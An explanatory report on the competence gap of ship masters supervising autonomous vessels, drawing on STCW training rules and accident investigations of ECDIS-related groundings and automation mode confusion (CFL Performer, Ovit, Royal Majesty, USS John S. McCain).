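# Why Experienced Ship Masters Struggle to Supervise Autonomous Vessels

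## What a master is trained for and what an autonomous ship asks

A ship's master commands the ship and is responsible for it. Masters of merchant ships rise through the deck department, whose officers navigate and keep watch on the bridge. They train under STCW, a set of rules for training, certification and watchkeeping that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, first adopted in 1978. These rules cover an industry of more than 50,000 merchant ships and 1.5 million seafarers, according to *Exploring technical and non-technical competencies of navigators for autonomous shipping* (Sharma and Kim, 2021).

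Some ships can now navigate for part of a voyage without anyone steering. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which governments have been able to apply voluntarily since 1 July 2026, every such ship still has a human master. But the master spends less time giving orders and more time judging what the software is doing and whether to take over from it. The master's certificate gives some support to the idea that masters struggle with this because they lack a technical background, but less than it first appears to.

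### How a deck officer becomes a master

The STCW convention sets the sea time required for each certificate, and the STCW Code lists what the holder must know and be able to do. *The Manila Amendments to the annex to the International Convention* (2010), from IMO's last major revision of the rules, gives the sea-time requirements. For the first certificate, officer in charge of a navigational watch, a candidate must be at least 18 and have 12 months at sea within an approved training programme, or 36 months outside one, with at least six of those months spent on supervised bridge watches. On ships of 3,000 gross tonnage or more, a chief mate (the second in command) needs another 12 months as a watch officer, while a master needs 36 months as a watch officer, or 24 if at least 12 of them were as chief mate. The shortest route to command of a large ship therefore takes three years of sea time,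 plus approved education and an assessment.

A first certificate may soon require less sea time. According to the Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026), IMO's working group provisionally intends to let simulator training ashore replace up to three months of it.

IMO also sorts shipboard work into three levels of responsibility in *The Manila Amendments to the Seafarers’ Training, Certification and Watchkeeping (STCW) Code* (2010). People at the support level carry out tasks under direction. Watch officers, at the operational level, keep direct control of the functions in their area. At the management level, the master, chief mate, chief engineer and second engineer must ensure that others perform those functions properly. So a master on a conventional ship already supervises people, but those people hold their own certificates and can answer questions.

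Sharma and Kim trace the framework to apprenticeship, in which seafarers earn a rank by showing they can do its tasks. This method suits situations that occur often. A trainee will meet many crossing ships in 12 months but may never see an automated system fail.

### What Table A-II/2 contains

IMO's *2010 Manila Amendments to the Seafarers' Training, Certification and Watchkeeping (STCW) Code* (2010) lists the competences for masters and chief mates of ships of 500 gross tonnage or more in a single table, A-II/2. Of its twenty entries, eleven cover navigation, three cover cargo, and six cover running the ship and caring for the people on board. For each entry, the table gives the knowledge required, the ways a candidate can demonstrate competence, and the criteria an assessor applies.

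One of the twenty entries concerns machinery, and requires the candidate to be able to "operate remote controls of propulsion plant and engineering systems and services". Remote controls here are the levers and panels from which an officer works machinery elsewhere in the ship, not controls for running a ship from shore. The entry lists only three knowledge requirements: the operating principles of marine power plants, ships' auxiliary machinery, and a general knowledge of engineering terms. Ship handling has eighteen, from squat in shallow water to clearing a fouled anchor.

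The table covers more electronics than its reputation might suggest. A master has to know the operating principles, limitations and sources of error of electronic navigational aids, and how to detect when one gives a wrong picture of the situation. Another entry covers evaluating information from every source, including ARPA, the radar function that tracks other ships and computes how close they will pass. A third covers ECDIS, the electronic chart system, including how to license, update, configure and back up its software. The master must also be able to use the ECDIS log to inspect alarm settings and user responses. These requirements build on the table for watch officers, A-II/1, in which Sharma and Kim count 66 items of knowledge and skill. Those items include the dangers of over-relying on ARPA and on ECDIS, and the change-over between automatic and manual steering.

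The master's table does not cover how software reaches a decision. It does not mention sensor fusion, which merges radar, cameras and other sensors into one picture, or machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The omission matters because knowledge of older equipment only partly applies to these systems. Radar has familiar errors, such as false echoes and reflections from waves, and an officer who has learned them will recognise them on the next ship. But a fused picture may not show which sensor contributed what, and a trained detector can miss a boat for a reason that no manual lists.

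IMO knows that the table is out of date. In 2025 its training sub-committee agreed a list of gaps in STCW, and the numbered version in IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) has 416 entries. One would add emerging technologies, data science skills, and the spoofing and jamming of position signals to Table A-II/2. Another concerns computer networks and cybersecurity, where existing requirements are partial and apply only to electro-technical officers, who specialise in a ship's electrical and electronic equipment. The entries are short and began as proposals from governments and organisations, so they show what regulators think is missing, but they don't include evidence that filling the gaps would make anyone a better supervisor.

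Training requirements will change slowly. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)* lists simulator training, search and rescue, non-technical skills and digital verification among the core topics of the current work on the deck and engine chapters. The timetable in IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* schedules the revised text for approval in 2029 or 2030, with adoption to follow at a date not yet set.

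### Deck and engine

A master can reach command with so little engineering because deck and engineer officers do separate jobs and qualify under separate chapters of the convention. A trainee engineer combines workshop training with sea service, including at least six months of supervised engine-room watches. Becoming chief engineer on a ship with a large engine then takes 36 months as an engineering watch officer, or 24 with enough time as second engineer. The chief engineer is responsible for propulsion and for maintaining the mechanical and electrical installations. Some certificates combine deck and engine functions, but the ordinary route to command requires no sea time in the engine room.

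The difference shows in the syllabus. STCW divides shipboard work into seven functions, and Table A-II/2, the table for masters, covers three of them. It leaves out marine engineering; electrical, electronic and control engineering; and maintenance and repair. The seventh function, radio, has a separate chapter. IMO's *Table A-III/2* requires chief engineers to know the design features and operative mechanism of diesel engines and steam turbines, while the master's table requires only their operating principles. A maritime college's course table for junior engineers, *Function: Marine engineering at the operational level*, includes electronic circuit elements, flowcharts for automatic systems and the characteristics of propulsion controls.

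Engineers therefore learn to reason about control systems, while deck officers mostly learn to use them. This gives engineers a real but limited advantage, because the systems they study run engines, generators and boilers rather than identifying whether a light on the horizon is a fishing boat. IMO lists data science and fault-finding in modern systems as gaps in the engineers' standard too. A chief engineer in the master's role would have better diagnostic habits, but at best a little more knowledge of navigation software.

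### From decision support to uncrewed ships

How much of this matters depends on how autonomous the ship is. On the least autonomous ships, software gives advice, such as a course to avoid another vessel, and an officer decides whether to follow it. On more autonomous ships, the system chooses and carries out the manoeuvre while the crew watch. People may also operate some or all functions from a remote operations centre ashore, with or without a crew on board. On the most autonomous ships, nobody is on board and the software makes the routine decisions.

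IMO defined four degrees of autonomy in 2018, but in the MASS Code it describes each function by its mode of operation, autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. The mode can change from one phase of a voyage to the next, so a ship may operate in several modes in one day. A ship is autonomous in this sense if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform; more automation alone does not make it so.

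### The supervisor's job, step by step

Suppose a small cargo ship is crossing a strait at night under an autonomous navigation system, with the master on the bridge. Another vessel approaches from starboard on a crossing course. The collision regulations require the cargo ship to keep out of the way, but it holds its course.

The master first has to know what the system is meant to do, including whether it handles crossing situations, at what distance it normally turns, and how much wind or traffic makes it unreliable. These facts are specific to one product on one ship, so they have to come from its maker, its documents and training on that type of equipment. Neither seamanship nor an engineering degree can supply them. The master uses them to build a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves that is good enough to predict its next move. The model includes the system's mode,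 the state that determines what the same input or display means. For example, turning a heading knob may alter course in one mode and do nothing in another.

Noticing a departure is mostly a matter of seamanship. An experienced officer who sees another ship's bearing stay steady while the distance shrinks knows that the ships are on course to collide. This is part of situational awareness, which IMO defines as perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the systems, comprehending their meaning and projecting their future status. On an autonomous ship, the master needs this awareness of both the sea and the software at once. If a display shows the system's planned track, the master can see early that a turn is missing, instead of finding out when the ship fails to turn.

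Automation bias and complacency both get in the way of supervision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system shows or does without checking it. A master with this bias may see a crossing ship but assume the software is responding correctly. Complacency is the decline in attention that follows when a system has been right for a long time. A complacent master looks less often and may miss the crossing ship entirely. Experience at sea does not obviously protect against either habit, and there is no clear reason why technical knowledge should.

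The case for technical knowledge is strongest when a supervisor has to work out why the ship hasn't turned for another vessel. The sensors may have missed the vessel, the software may have mistaken it for a buoy, or the software may have everything right and be due to turn in two minutes. These cases look identical from the bridge windows. Someone who understands detection and classification will think of all three, while someone who doesn't may think only that the system is broken. But even an expert needs information from the system to tell which it is, and can only guess if the display doesn't show it.

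The MASS Code assigns part of this task to others. Under its maintenance chapter, qualified persons, on board or remote, should verify the cause of faults and correct them. That is sensible for a failing sensor, but it helps less when another ship is two miles off and the master quickly needs a rough answer, chiefly about whether the rest of the picture is still trustworthy.

To decide whether to intervene, a master again uses seamanship to judge sea room, stopping distance, the other traffic and what the officer on the other ship will expect. The master must also predict what the software will do if left alone, which depends on the mental model. A master who steps in too early may cancel a sound manoeuvre halfway through.

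The last step is the takeover, when control passes from the automatic system to a person. Ship handling is the strongest part of the master's training, and watch officers already practise taking the wheel back from an autopilot. But an autopilot mainly holds a heading, while an autonomous navigation system may be keeping the lookout, planning the route and avoiding collisions together. The master again needs information about the system, in this case to know which of these functions stop when he or she takes the controls and which continue. IMO asks that the crew or remote operator have "ample time and sufficient information" to build situational awareness and assume responsibility.

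### Three explanations for a structural gap

A competence gap is the difference between what a task requires a person to know and do and what that person's training and experience supply. It is structural when certification, design, approval, purchasing or staffing causes it, so that it recurs whoever holds the post. A master who learned little from the radar course has a personal gap, which replacing the master would remove. But if nobody on board can explain how the navigation software behaves in fog, a new master will have the same problem.

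Education can produce such a gap. Pan, Oksavik and Hildre (2020), in *Simulator as a Tool for the Future Maritime Education and Research*, describe how Norway trains seafarers in vocational schools and technical colleges, while universities teach the technicians who design maritime simulations. They find no overlap between the two groups. Each group lacks knowledge the other has, since the technicians have little experience of work at sea and the seafarers know too little about what the simulators can and cannot do. This is a discussion paper about training equipment, with no measurements, and it does not show that the same split harms supervision on a working ship.

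If supervision of autonomous ships suffers from a structural gap, at least three explanations compete for it, and each is a hypothesis.

Masters may struggle because they lack technical knowledge, which both Table A-II/2 and IMO's list of gaps make plausible. If this is the main cause, masters with an engineering or software background should supervise the same system noticeably better than masters without one, especially at finding the cause of a fault. Those who set the certification requirements would then be responsible for fixing the problem.

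The problem may instead be that the system does not show supervisors the information they need. If so, technically trained people should fail at much the same points as everyone else, and a better display should help both groups. Designers and the authorities that approve their work would then need to fix the problem, and more training for masters would achieve little.

The organisation may also give masters too little training or time. A shipowner can buy a well-designed system with a clear display and still put a master in charge of it after an afternoon's introduction, or give one person too much to watch. If so, the same people should improve markedly on the same equipment once they have enough time to use it and type-specific training, meaning training on the make and model fitted.

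All three causes can be at work on one ship, and an accident report will often contain signs of each. They are easy to confuse, because a master who misreads a poor display looks ignorant, while one with no training on the system will find even a good display poor. Researchers can separate the causes by holding two fixed and varying the third, for example by comparing masters and engineers who have had equal hours of training and are using the same display.

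## How electronic charts were introduced

Shipping has already given software part of the navigator's work, and accident investigators have followed the results closely. An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) shows a digital chart, uses satellite signals to mark the ship's position on it continuously, and sounds an alarm when the ship approaches water that the system's settings treat as unsafe. It does not choose a course or avoid other vessels, so it is much easier to supervise than an autonomous navigation system. Even so, certified officers have run ships aground while following routes on ECDIS, in one case after training on the exact model installed on the ship.

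### The timetable and the training

ECDIS became compulsory in stages under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. The dates below come from *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

| Ships on international voyages | Gross tonnage | New ships built from | Older ships, by first survey after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger ships | 500 and over | 1 July 2012 | 1 July 2014 |
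| Tankers | 3,000 and over | 1 July 2012 | 1 July 2015 |
| Other cargo ships | 50,000 and over | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2016 |
| Other cargo ships | 20,000 to 50,000 | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2017 |
| Other cargo ships | 10,000 to 20,000 | 1 July 2013 | 1 July 2018 |
| Other cargo ships | 3,000 to 10,000 | 1 July 2014 | No requirement |

Owners could also fit ECDIS voluntarily and stop carrying paper charts if they had an approved backup, such as a second ECDIS. The owners of CFL Performer and Ovit, two ships that later ran aground, did this before any deadline applied to them.

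Compulsory training came later than the equipment. In 2000 IMO published an outline for a 40-hour generic course, covering what all ECDIS have in common. Participants only had to attend, not pass an examination. In 2008 no international rule required officers to take even that course, according to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of CFL Performer* (2008). IMO added specific ECDIS skills to its competence tables in 2010, but it let flag states (the countries where ships are registered) and shipowners decide whether officers also needed type-specific training.

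They had good reason to want it. IMO's performance standard lists the functions that every ECDIS must have, but it does not prescribe menus or terms, and by 2014 more than 30 manufacturers were selling systems with their own interfaces. On any of them, an officer has to set how far ahead of the ship the system searches for danger. Furuno, which made CFL Performer's system, called this search area a watch vector, while Maris, which made Ovit's, called it a guard zone. Furuno's manual ran to more than 600 pages. A ferry's third officer, interviewed for MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), had looked up "guard zone" in another maker's manual and found nothing, because that maker's term was "lookahead".

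### Why the safety contour causes needless alarms

The safety contour is the line between water that ECDIS treats as safe and water that it treats as unsafe. Suppose a ship has a draught of 10 m, and its officer wants another 2 m for clearance under the keel and for squat, the extra sinking of a moving hull in shallow water. The officer enters 12 m, but the system can only use depth contours already in the chart, which in this case are at 10 m and 20 m. Water between those contours may be 11 m deep, which is too shallow for the ship, or 19 m deep, which is ample. The chart's contours do not show where the depth reaches 12 m, so the system uses the next deeper one, at 20 m.

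Now the ship heads for a channel 15 m deep. That is 3 m deeper than the officer asked for, but the display colours the whole channel as unsafe. ECDIS also checks an area ahead of the bow, which the officer sets as a time and an angle, and sounds an alarm when that area touches the 20 m contour. At 12 knots with a five-minute setting, the alarm sounds one nautical mile before the contour. The officer checks, finds nothing wrong and acknowledges the alarm, but may stop checking after enough channels like this one.

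A bank only 9 m deep in the middle of the channel may then bring no new warning. The ship is already inside the 20 m contour, so it does not cross that line again, and on the Maris system an acknowledged alarm stayed silent for as long as the ship remained past the limit. The officer would have to spot the bank from the depth figures on the chart. Maris had a second alarm, but it sounded only once the depth at the ship's own position fell below a separate setting, the safety depth. The officer could avoid the needless alarms by entering 10 m instead of 12 m, but the display would then show water 11 m deep as safe.

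The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO, 2026), which publishes charts, calls the problem a structural limitation of how chart makers built electronic charts, often with contour intervals taken from paper charts. The result is worse if an officer enters no value, because the IMO standard then sets the safety contour at 30 m, whether the ship is a coaster or a large tanker.

Investigators for a 2021 study by MAIB and DMAIB, the Danish accident investigation board, met officers who coped by leaving alarm settings blank, muting alarms or acknowledging them without checking. Where the software had no mute function, some disabled the sounder. DMAIB cites a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silence alarms without investigating. Among third officers, the most junior group, 60% agreed.

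Alarms are most frequent near port, where a pilot is often on board and the whole bridge team is already looking out of the window, so silencing them there may do little harm. The investigators found it harder to understand why officers also silenced them on coastal passages, where alarms are rarer and an officer alone on watch most needs them. Settings left over from the last port might explain some cases, though the study did not test this.

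### CFL Performer, 2008

On 12 May 2008 the cargo ship CFL Performer ran onto Haisborough Sand, off eastern England, while carrying bauxite from Suriname to Grimsby. The evening before, the master had asked the chief officer to change the route so that the ship would arrive an hour earlier. The chief officer drew a new one in about five minutes, and the master helped choose the turning points. The ship had a draught of about 6 m, but the new route crossed the sandbank, where the charted depth was less than 2 m.

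The ECDIS had a page for checking routes against charted dangers, but nobody used it. The route's title stayed red on the screen, showing that it crossed the safety contour or some other danger, but the system still let the crew follow it. The safety contour alarm never sounded during the voyage because it worked only if someone had set a watch vector. When the master felt the ship's vibration change and asked about the depth, the second officer looked at the ECDIS and reported no cause for concern. Minutes later the ship was aground, and the second officer then switched to a more detailed scale and saw the shallow water.

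The supplier had trained the ship's original officers in November 2007, in two sessions of four to five hours. The officers on board in May 2008 had joined later and received no training. The chief and second officers had used ECDIS on other ships, but the master had never used an electronic navigation system in his 22 years at sea. MAIB found that none of them knew what the safety contour meant, how to set a watch vector or how to use the checking page.

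This fits the organisational explanation, since the owner bought a capable system and arranged training for only one set of officers. But the second officer also passed two buoys near the bank without asking why they were there, and spent much of the watch preparing for audits. The ship might have grounded for those reasons even with a paper chart.

The MAIB recommended compulsory training with an examination, and encouraged owners to add courses on the equipment fitted to their ships. Five years later, a tanker went aground in much the same way, although its officers had taken both kinds of course.

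### Ovit, 2013

The chemical tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait on 18 September 2013 while following a route that passed directly over the bank. All its deck officers had taken a generic ECDIS course and a course on the Maris 900, the model on board, from a provider that Maris had authorised. MAIB still found their knowledge "wholly inadequate".

An inexperienced third officer had planned the route and checked it by scrolling along it on the screen. The safety contour was at 30 m, the factory setting. The company's formula gave (7.9 m draught + 1 m squat) × 1.5 = 13.35 m, which the system would have rounded up to the 20 m contour. With the 30 m setting, the ship crossed the contour so routinely that officers probably often ignored it. The chief officer, who was on watch, was using a chart at a scale of 1:350,000, although the ship had one at 1:45,000. Bars across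 the display indicated that detail might be missing, but the chief officer did not recognise what they meant.

The alarm could not have sounded because the system was not sending a signal to its loudspeaker. This may have been the case since installation, and the officers had put up with it for a long time. Someone had also set an option for highlighting dangers to "never", which almost certainly disabled the safety contour alarm. The IMO standard requires this alarm.

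After the accident, investigators showed the officers the system's route-check page, which listed a risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. The officers saw the words "no alarms" lower on the same page and concluded that the route was clear, but those words referred to the data coming into the system. Better training or a clearer page might have prevented the misreading.

A third safeguard failed ashore. Dover Coastguard had a system that sounded an alarm when a ship headed for the bank, and it went off 23 minutes before the grounding. An unsupervised trainee, busy on the radio with another ship, selected "authorise" instead of "acknowledge". Both silenced the alarm, but only "acknowledge" would have let it sound again as the ship came closer.

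The grounding of the Ovit is evidence that a course on the right equipment is not enough. It does not show that such courses are useless, because this one seems to have worked badly for the master, who most needed it. He had held a master's certificate for eight years, sat in class with junior officers and was embarrassed to ask questions. He then spent three months on board without learning the system. MAIB also criticised his leadership and the watchkeeping. The lookout saw the lights ahead but did not report them, and the chief officer took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

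The officers on both ships lacked technical knowledge of the settings and what they do, which is quite different from knowledge of engineering or programming. No one misread a control mode, as crews have in other accidents. An officer with a technical background might have explored the menus sooner, but neither investigation included such an officer to compare with the others.

### Interviews with 155 users

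To find out whether such crews were unusual, MAIB and DMAIB interviewed 155 ECDIS users, working from prepared topics but letting the conversation develop. Between February and July 2018 they also observed crews at work on 31 ships of various types in European waters.

Most officers were confident with everyday functions such as plotting a route, but the majority found it hard to explain safety settings, alerts or sensor errors. Some of those who planned voyages did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth. Some avoided changing settings because they feared they would be unable to restore them. One chief officer compared ECDIS to a phone with 50 apps, most of which its owner does not understand. DMAIB reports these gaps across nationalities, ages and ship types, which is consistent with a structural problem.

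The users who did have expert knowledge had gone through comprehensive generic and type-specific training, mostly at cruise and tanker companies. Training seems to have worked for them, though the well-integrated bridges and established routines on many cruise ships may also have helped.

The study also offers some support for the technical explanation. On ships with integrated bridges, most users had only a superficial grasp of how the ECDIS depended on radar, satellite positioning and other equipment. This caused no trouble in daily navigation, but it would matter when something failed, because few users had practised diagnosing faults and most relied on technicians ashore. An officer who had to take over quickly would start with minimal information and need time to work out what the system was still doing correctly. The paper-chart skills that the officer would fall back on were also fading.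 An engineering degree would only partly help, because these users needed to understand how the equipment on their own ship fitted together.

The study was qualitative, so it cannot show what proportion of officers worldwide have these problems, but more recent figures suggest that they persist. In 2026 the insurer NorthStandard published assessment results from almost 120 of its members (Ship Management International, *ETA ‘Learning from the Data’ report offers first ever industry benchmark*). Two-thirds of bridge teams could not identify chart updates, and nearly half did not give priority to the correct chart scale when planning (The Maritime Executive, *ETA report offers first ever industry benchmark of ECDIS knowledge*). UKHO, citing NorthStandard, reports that over two-thirds lacked the knowledge to set the safety contour correctly.

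MAIB and DMAIB concluded that ECDIS was still in its "implementation phase" after nearly two decades in service. They blamed "deep-rooted, structural flaws" in how the industry introduces technology, particularly at IMO, which had few ways to collect users' experience and whose committees met too rarely to act on it. They made no formal recommendations because the remedies would need international agreement.

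### How hard-to-use equipment passes approval

An ECDIS needs type approval, a certificate for the model as a whole, before its maker can sell it as a replacement for paper charts. IMO's performance standard sets out what the equipment must do. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, turns those requirements into tests, and an approval body carries them out. Germany's maritime agency approved the Furuno system on CFL Performer, and the classification society DNV approved the Maris 900 on Ovit.

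The tests show that a function works once someone has set it up, so a product can meet the requirement even if many of its users never find the setting. For instance, the standard requires an alarm if the ship is going to cross the safety contour within a time "set by the mariner". CFL Performer's system could sound this alarm if a time was set, but the officers did not know about the setting and heard nothing.

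Some of the difficulty comes from the standard, which contains the 30 m default and makes the safety contour alarm mandatory, so manufacturers could not make a quieter system by leaving the alarm out. The rules also allow a chart area as small as 270 by 270 mm, much smaller than a paper chart, and officers complained about small screens. Systems can also be approved without fully meeting the standard. On Ovit, an ordinary menu option could apparently disable a mandatory alarm, and investigators could not recover the ship's track from a system that should have stored it.

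Manufacturers told MAIB and DMAIB that seafarers had taken part in designing ECDIS, but the investigators concluded that available technology and technical standards had shaped it more than the users' work had. They thought designers had automated many warnings because they could, without fully testing them on different kinds of bridge or with different crew sizes and chart data. Pan and colleagues describe a similar split between the people who design maritime simulators and the seafarers who use them. By the time the MAIB and DMAIB study appeared, IMO had issued guidelines for more uniform displays, which the investigators cautiously welcomed. IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships includes provisions on human-centred design.

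After the Ovit grounding, the UK's chief inspector of marine accidents, Steve Clinch, wrote that training and company culture "can only go so far" while certified systems let people switch off key safety features.

### Whether ECDIS made ships safer

Most users of ECDIS think it has made navigation safer despite these problems. It shows the ship's current position, whereas officers used to plot past positions by hand at intervals, and it leaves them more time to keep a lookout. Users all agreed that this contributes to safety, according to the investigators' joint statement in the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021). Nearly all the masters of paperless ships in the study said they would not go back to paper. In *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 active seafarers, most respondents also thought ECDIS improved safety, though they raised concerns about training and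 inconsistent use of the safety contour. Tom Mellor of the UK Hydrographic Office told Ship Management International that ECDIS "demonstrably improves navigational safety" when people use it properly.

These are opinions, and they do not compare how often ships ran aground before and after ECDIS. But accident reports are also lopsided, because they leave out the groundings that ECDIS prevented. Ships also ran aground without ECDIS. In 2006 the bulk carrier Lowlands Maine hit the Varne Bank after a third officer fixed the position, saw that the ship was back on its track and failed to turn onto the planned course. ECDIS plays no part in MAIB's account of that accident, and a continuous display of the ship's position might have made the mistake obvious.

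The defenders are probably right about the overall effect. Users most praise the live position display, which needs almost no setup. But the grounding warnings, which failed on CFL Performer and Ovit, depend on settings that many officers do not understand.

### The S-100 chart standard

A new standard may solve the problem with the safety contour. S-100, from the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), is a framework for digital charts and other marine data. One of its products, S-102, supplies depth as a fine grid instead of a few contour lines. With this data, an ECDIS could draw a 12 m contour for the ship that needs 12 m of water. It would then show the 15 m channel as safe and sound the alarm for the 9 m bank.

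Mariners have also had some say in the equipment before it reaches ships. Mellor (2026), in *How the Industry is Building S-100 Readiness*, describes trials they took part in alongside ports, chart makers and technology companies. Hydro International's *New milestone for S-100 ecosystem as Phase 1 enters into force* reports that in a New Zealand test of channels with S-102 data, understanding of the charted surroundings in emergencies improved by 19% and support for decisions by 58%. These results are encouraging, but they come from well-surveyed channels and will not carry over to the many waters without detailed depth data.

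The introduction of S-100 looks more familiar. Ships have been allowed to use S-100 ECDIS since 1 January 2026, and all new systems must comply from 1 January 2029, according to IHO's *Major Milestone Achieved in Transition to Smart Navigation*. Yet no commercial version was on sale when the first phase began. ABS's *Brief* (2026) records that an IMO sub-committee was still finalising draft guidance on secure data connections for these systems in June 2026.

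Officers will also have to work with two kinds of chart for years. New systems will still display the old charts, and mariners will be able to switch between old and new, which UKHO (2025) calls "dual fuelling". An officer who enters 12 m might then get a 12 m line on one chart and a 20 m line on the other, and would have to know which chart was on the screen. The training rules are behind again, since the STCW revision is still years from approval.

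## Three accidents in which the crew misread the automation

The officers on CFL Performer and Ovit did not know how to set up their warnings. In three other accidents, the crews were wrong about what the automation was doing. This is mode confusion, acting as though a system is in one mode when it is in another. On 20 January 1992, for example, the pilots of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead, because the displays for the two modes looked almost identical, and the aircraft hit a mountainside. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites that crash in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), its report on a cruise ship whose officers did not notice a change of mode for more than 30 hours.

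### Royal Majesty, 1995

Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" order. Within about an hour, the GPS antenna cable separated at its connector. The cable ran unprotected across the bridge roof, where crew sometimes walked. The receiver lost satellite data briefly at 12:52 and permanently at about 13:11.

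The receiver then changed automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates where a ship is from its last known position, compass heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not allow for drift caused by wind and current. For the next day, a wind of about 16 knots blew from the east-north-east. A wind of that speed can produce a current of 0.32 knots, or nearly eight miles of drift in 24 hours. The wind also pushed directly on the ship's large superstructure. By the time Royal Majesty ran aground, it was 17 miles west of its route.

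The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, but this fault could not trigger it. The autopilot, from the German company STN Atlas, continuously calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if that position was more than 200 m from the GPS receiver's. This check is useful while the receiver has satellite data. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched however far the ship drifted.

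The receiver, made by the American company Raytheon, marked its data as invalid. Raytheon assumed that other equipment would check the mark, but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to check it. Its designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or a position that never changed. The industry's data standard had no code for a GPS receiver in dead-reckoning mode, so each company had made its own assumptions. The only signs on the bridge were a one-second burst of chirps and the letters "DR" and "SOL" in small type on the receiver, which was in the chart room behind the officers' console. The receiver could also have triggered a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

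The officers believed they were on the planned route. On earlier voyages, they had seen GPS fail for a few minutes at a time. The map on the radar jumped about during those failures, and the loud alarm usually sounded. This time they heard no alarm, so they had no reason to suspect a fault. They also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they used the same GPS receiver, so the chart matched the screen.

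On the second evening, the officers missed several signs that the ship was in the wrong place. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye, and he did not tell the master that he had been unable to check. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then a group of high red lights, later identified as lights on Nantucket Island. The second officer, by then on watch, took no action. He told the master he had seen the next buoy in the lanes, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Soon after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and at 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal.

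Either of two simple checks would have exposed the error. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on board, showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer said he had compared it with GPS twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two. The echo sounder's shallow-water alarm was still at zero, the harbour setting, instead of the officers' usual 3 m under the keel. At 3 m, it could have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

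The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, describing them as "sailing the map display". It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the signs, and criticised the international standards for training and equipment.

The master had been at sea for 32 years, and the chief officer held a master's certificate and had spent 30 of the previous 36 months as a watch officer on this ship, so a lack of experience does not explain the accident. But none of the officers had used an integrated bridge before joining, and the company had not bought the courses that STN Atlas offered. New officers learned from colleagues for a few weeks, without a checklist or an examination, and mostly while everything was working. This supports the organisational explanation, though three years of routine use may teach an officer very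 little about how a system fails.

The evidence that the officers lacked technical knowledge is weaker. They knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, and the master said he had read all the manuals. Someone trained in control engineering might have asked whether the alarm was comparing two independent positions. But that person would also have needed to know how the receiver was configured, and even STN Atlas did not know that the receiver would change to dead reckoning. The NTSB thought a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part could fail and what would follow, would probably have revealed the problem. Designers and installers would have to do that analysis before the ship sailed. A better warning would have helped the officers more directly, as the NTSB concluded that an alarm they had to silence by hand would have alerted them shortly after they left Bermuda.

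### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The helmsman had reported a loss of steering, but the steering was working the whole time.

A year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional controls with a touch-screen system from the defence company Northrop Grumman. Miller, Rose and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica found that it raised 63 alerts in August 2017 alone, most of them about steering. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, distrusted the system and often had the crew steer in backup manual mode, which turned off some automatic functions.

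That mode also removed a safeguard. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering could pass between control stations only if sailors at both pressed a button. Backup manual mode let any station take control alone, so that the crew could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain does not seem to have understood this risk, and Miller and colleagues report that the Navy did not fully understand it either.

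The throttles for the ship's two propellers also had two modes. When a sailor "ganged" the throttles, moving one moved both. Otherwise, each throttle set the speed of one propeller. The times below come from the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:36 | The captain orders backup manual steering |
| About 05:19 | The captain sees the helmsman struggling and orders a second sailor, at the next station, to take over the throttles |
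| 05:20:39 | The second sailor's station takes control of the steering as well, and the rudders move to the centre |
| 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering, with the tanker about 530 m away |
| 05:22:05 | The captain orders 10 knots, but only the port propeller slows |
| 05:23:01 | An emergency station at the stern takes control of the steering |
| 05:23:16 | The helmsman's station takes it back |
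| 05:23:24 | The second sailor matches the throttles |
| 05:23:27 | The emergency station takes the steering again |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide |

The ship started drifting to port when the rudders centred, because the helmsman had been holding them slightly to starboard against a current. It turned faster because the starboard propeller was still turning at full speed while the port one slowed. The emergency station then briefly put the rudders hard to port.

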